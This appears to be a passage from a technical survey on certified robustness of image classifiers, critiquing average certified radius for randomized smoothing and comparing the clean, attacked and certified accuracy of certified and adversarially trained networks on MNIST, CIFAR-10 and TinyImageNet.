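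Even a classifier that always returns the same class can have a high average certified radius. It is correct on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images and gets the largest radius that 100,000 votes allow on each of them, $3.81\sigma$, so its average is $0.381\sigma$. At $\sigma=2$ the average is 0.76, well above the 0.5 of Cohen's network, and it grows without limit as $\sigma$ increases. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes both criticisms and reports that training methods with a higher average made networks less robust on hard images. Certified accuracy at several stated radii, along with clean accuracy, shows this trade-off.

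### How much accuracy a proof costs

The next table compares the best certified CNN7 networks with the best adversarially trained ones at the same norm and radius, to measure how much accuracy is lost in exchange for certification. The adversarial training column gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for the better of the two methods in CTBench. The last column gives clean and certified accuracy for AD-CERT.

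| Setting | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean / attacked | AD-CERT, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% / 98.97% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.51% / 95.02% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 89.18% / 72.42% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.95% / 42.48% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.79% / 33.16% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

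Certification lowers robust accuracy by about one point or less on MNIST, about seven points on CIFAR-10, and five on TinyImageNet, or 2.5 with the retuned MTL-IBP. These are upper estimates of the drop, because accuracy under attack may overstate the true robustness of the adversarially trained networks.

The gap is much larger when researchers can choose the network and the data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a much larger network and generated images. That is about 34 points above SortNet's 40.39%, the highest certified accuracy at that radius in the comparisons above. With CNN7, the two kinds of training differ by fewer than seven points, so most of the larger gap comes from how much adversarial training gains from scale and data. It is not known whether certified training could gain as much at this radius. At 2/255,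 Kaulen and colleagues found that a wider CNN7 gave very good results, but some networks of standard width, and even a five-layer one, also reached the combined fronts.

Clean accuracy often falls by more than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training lowers it by 12.3 points and AD-CERT by 37.6.
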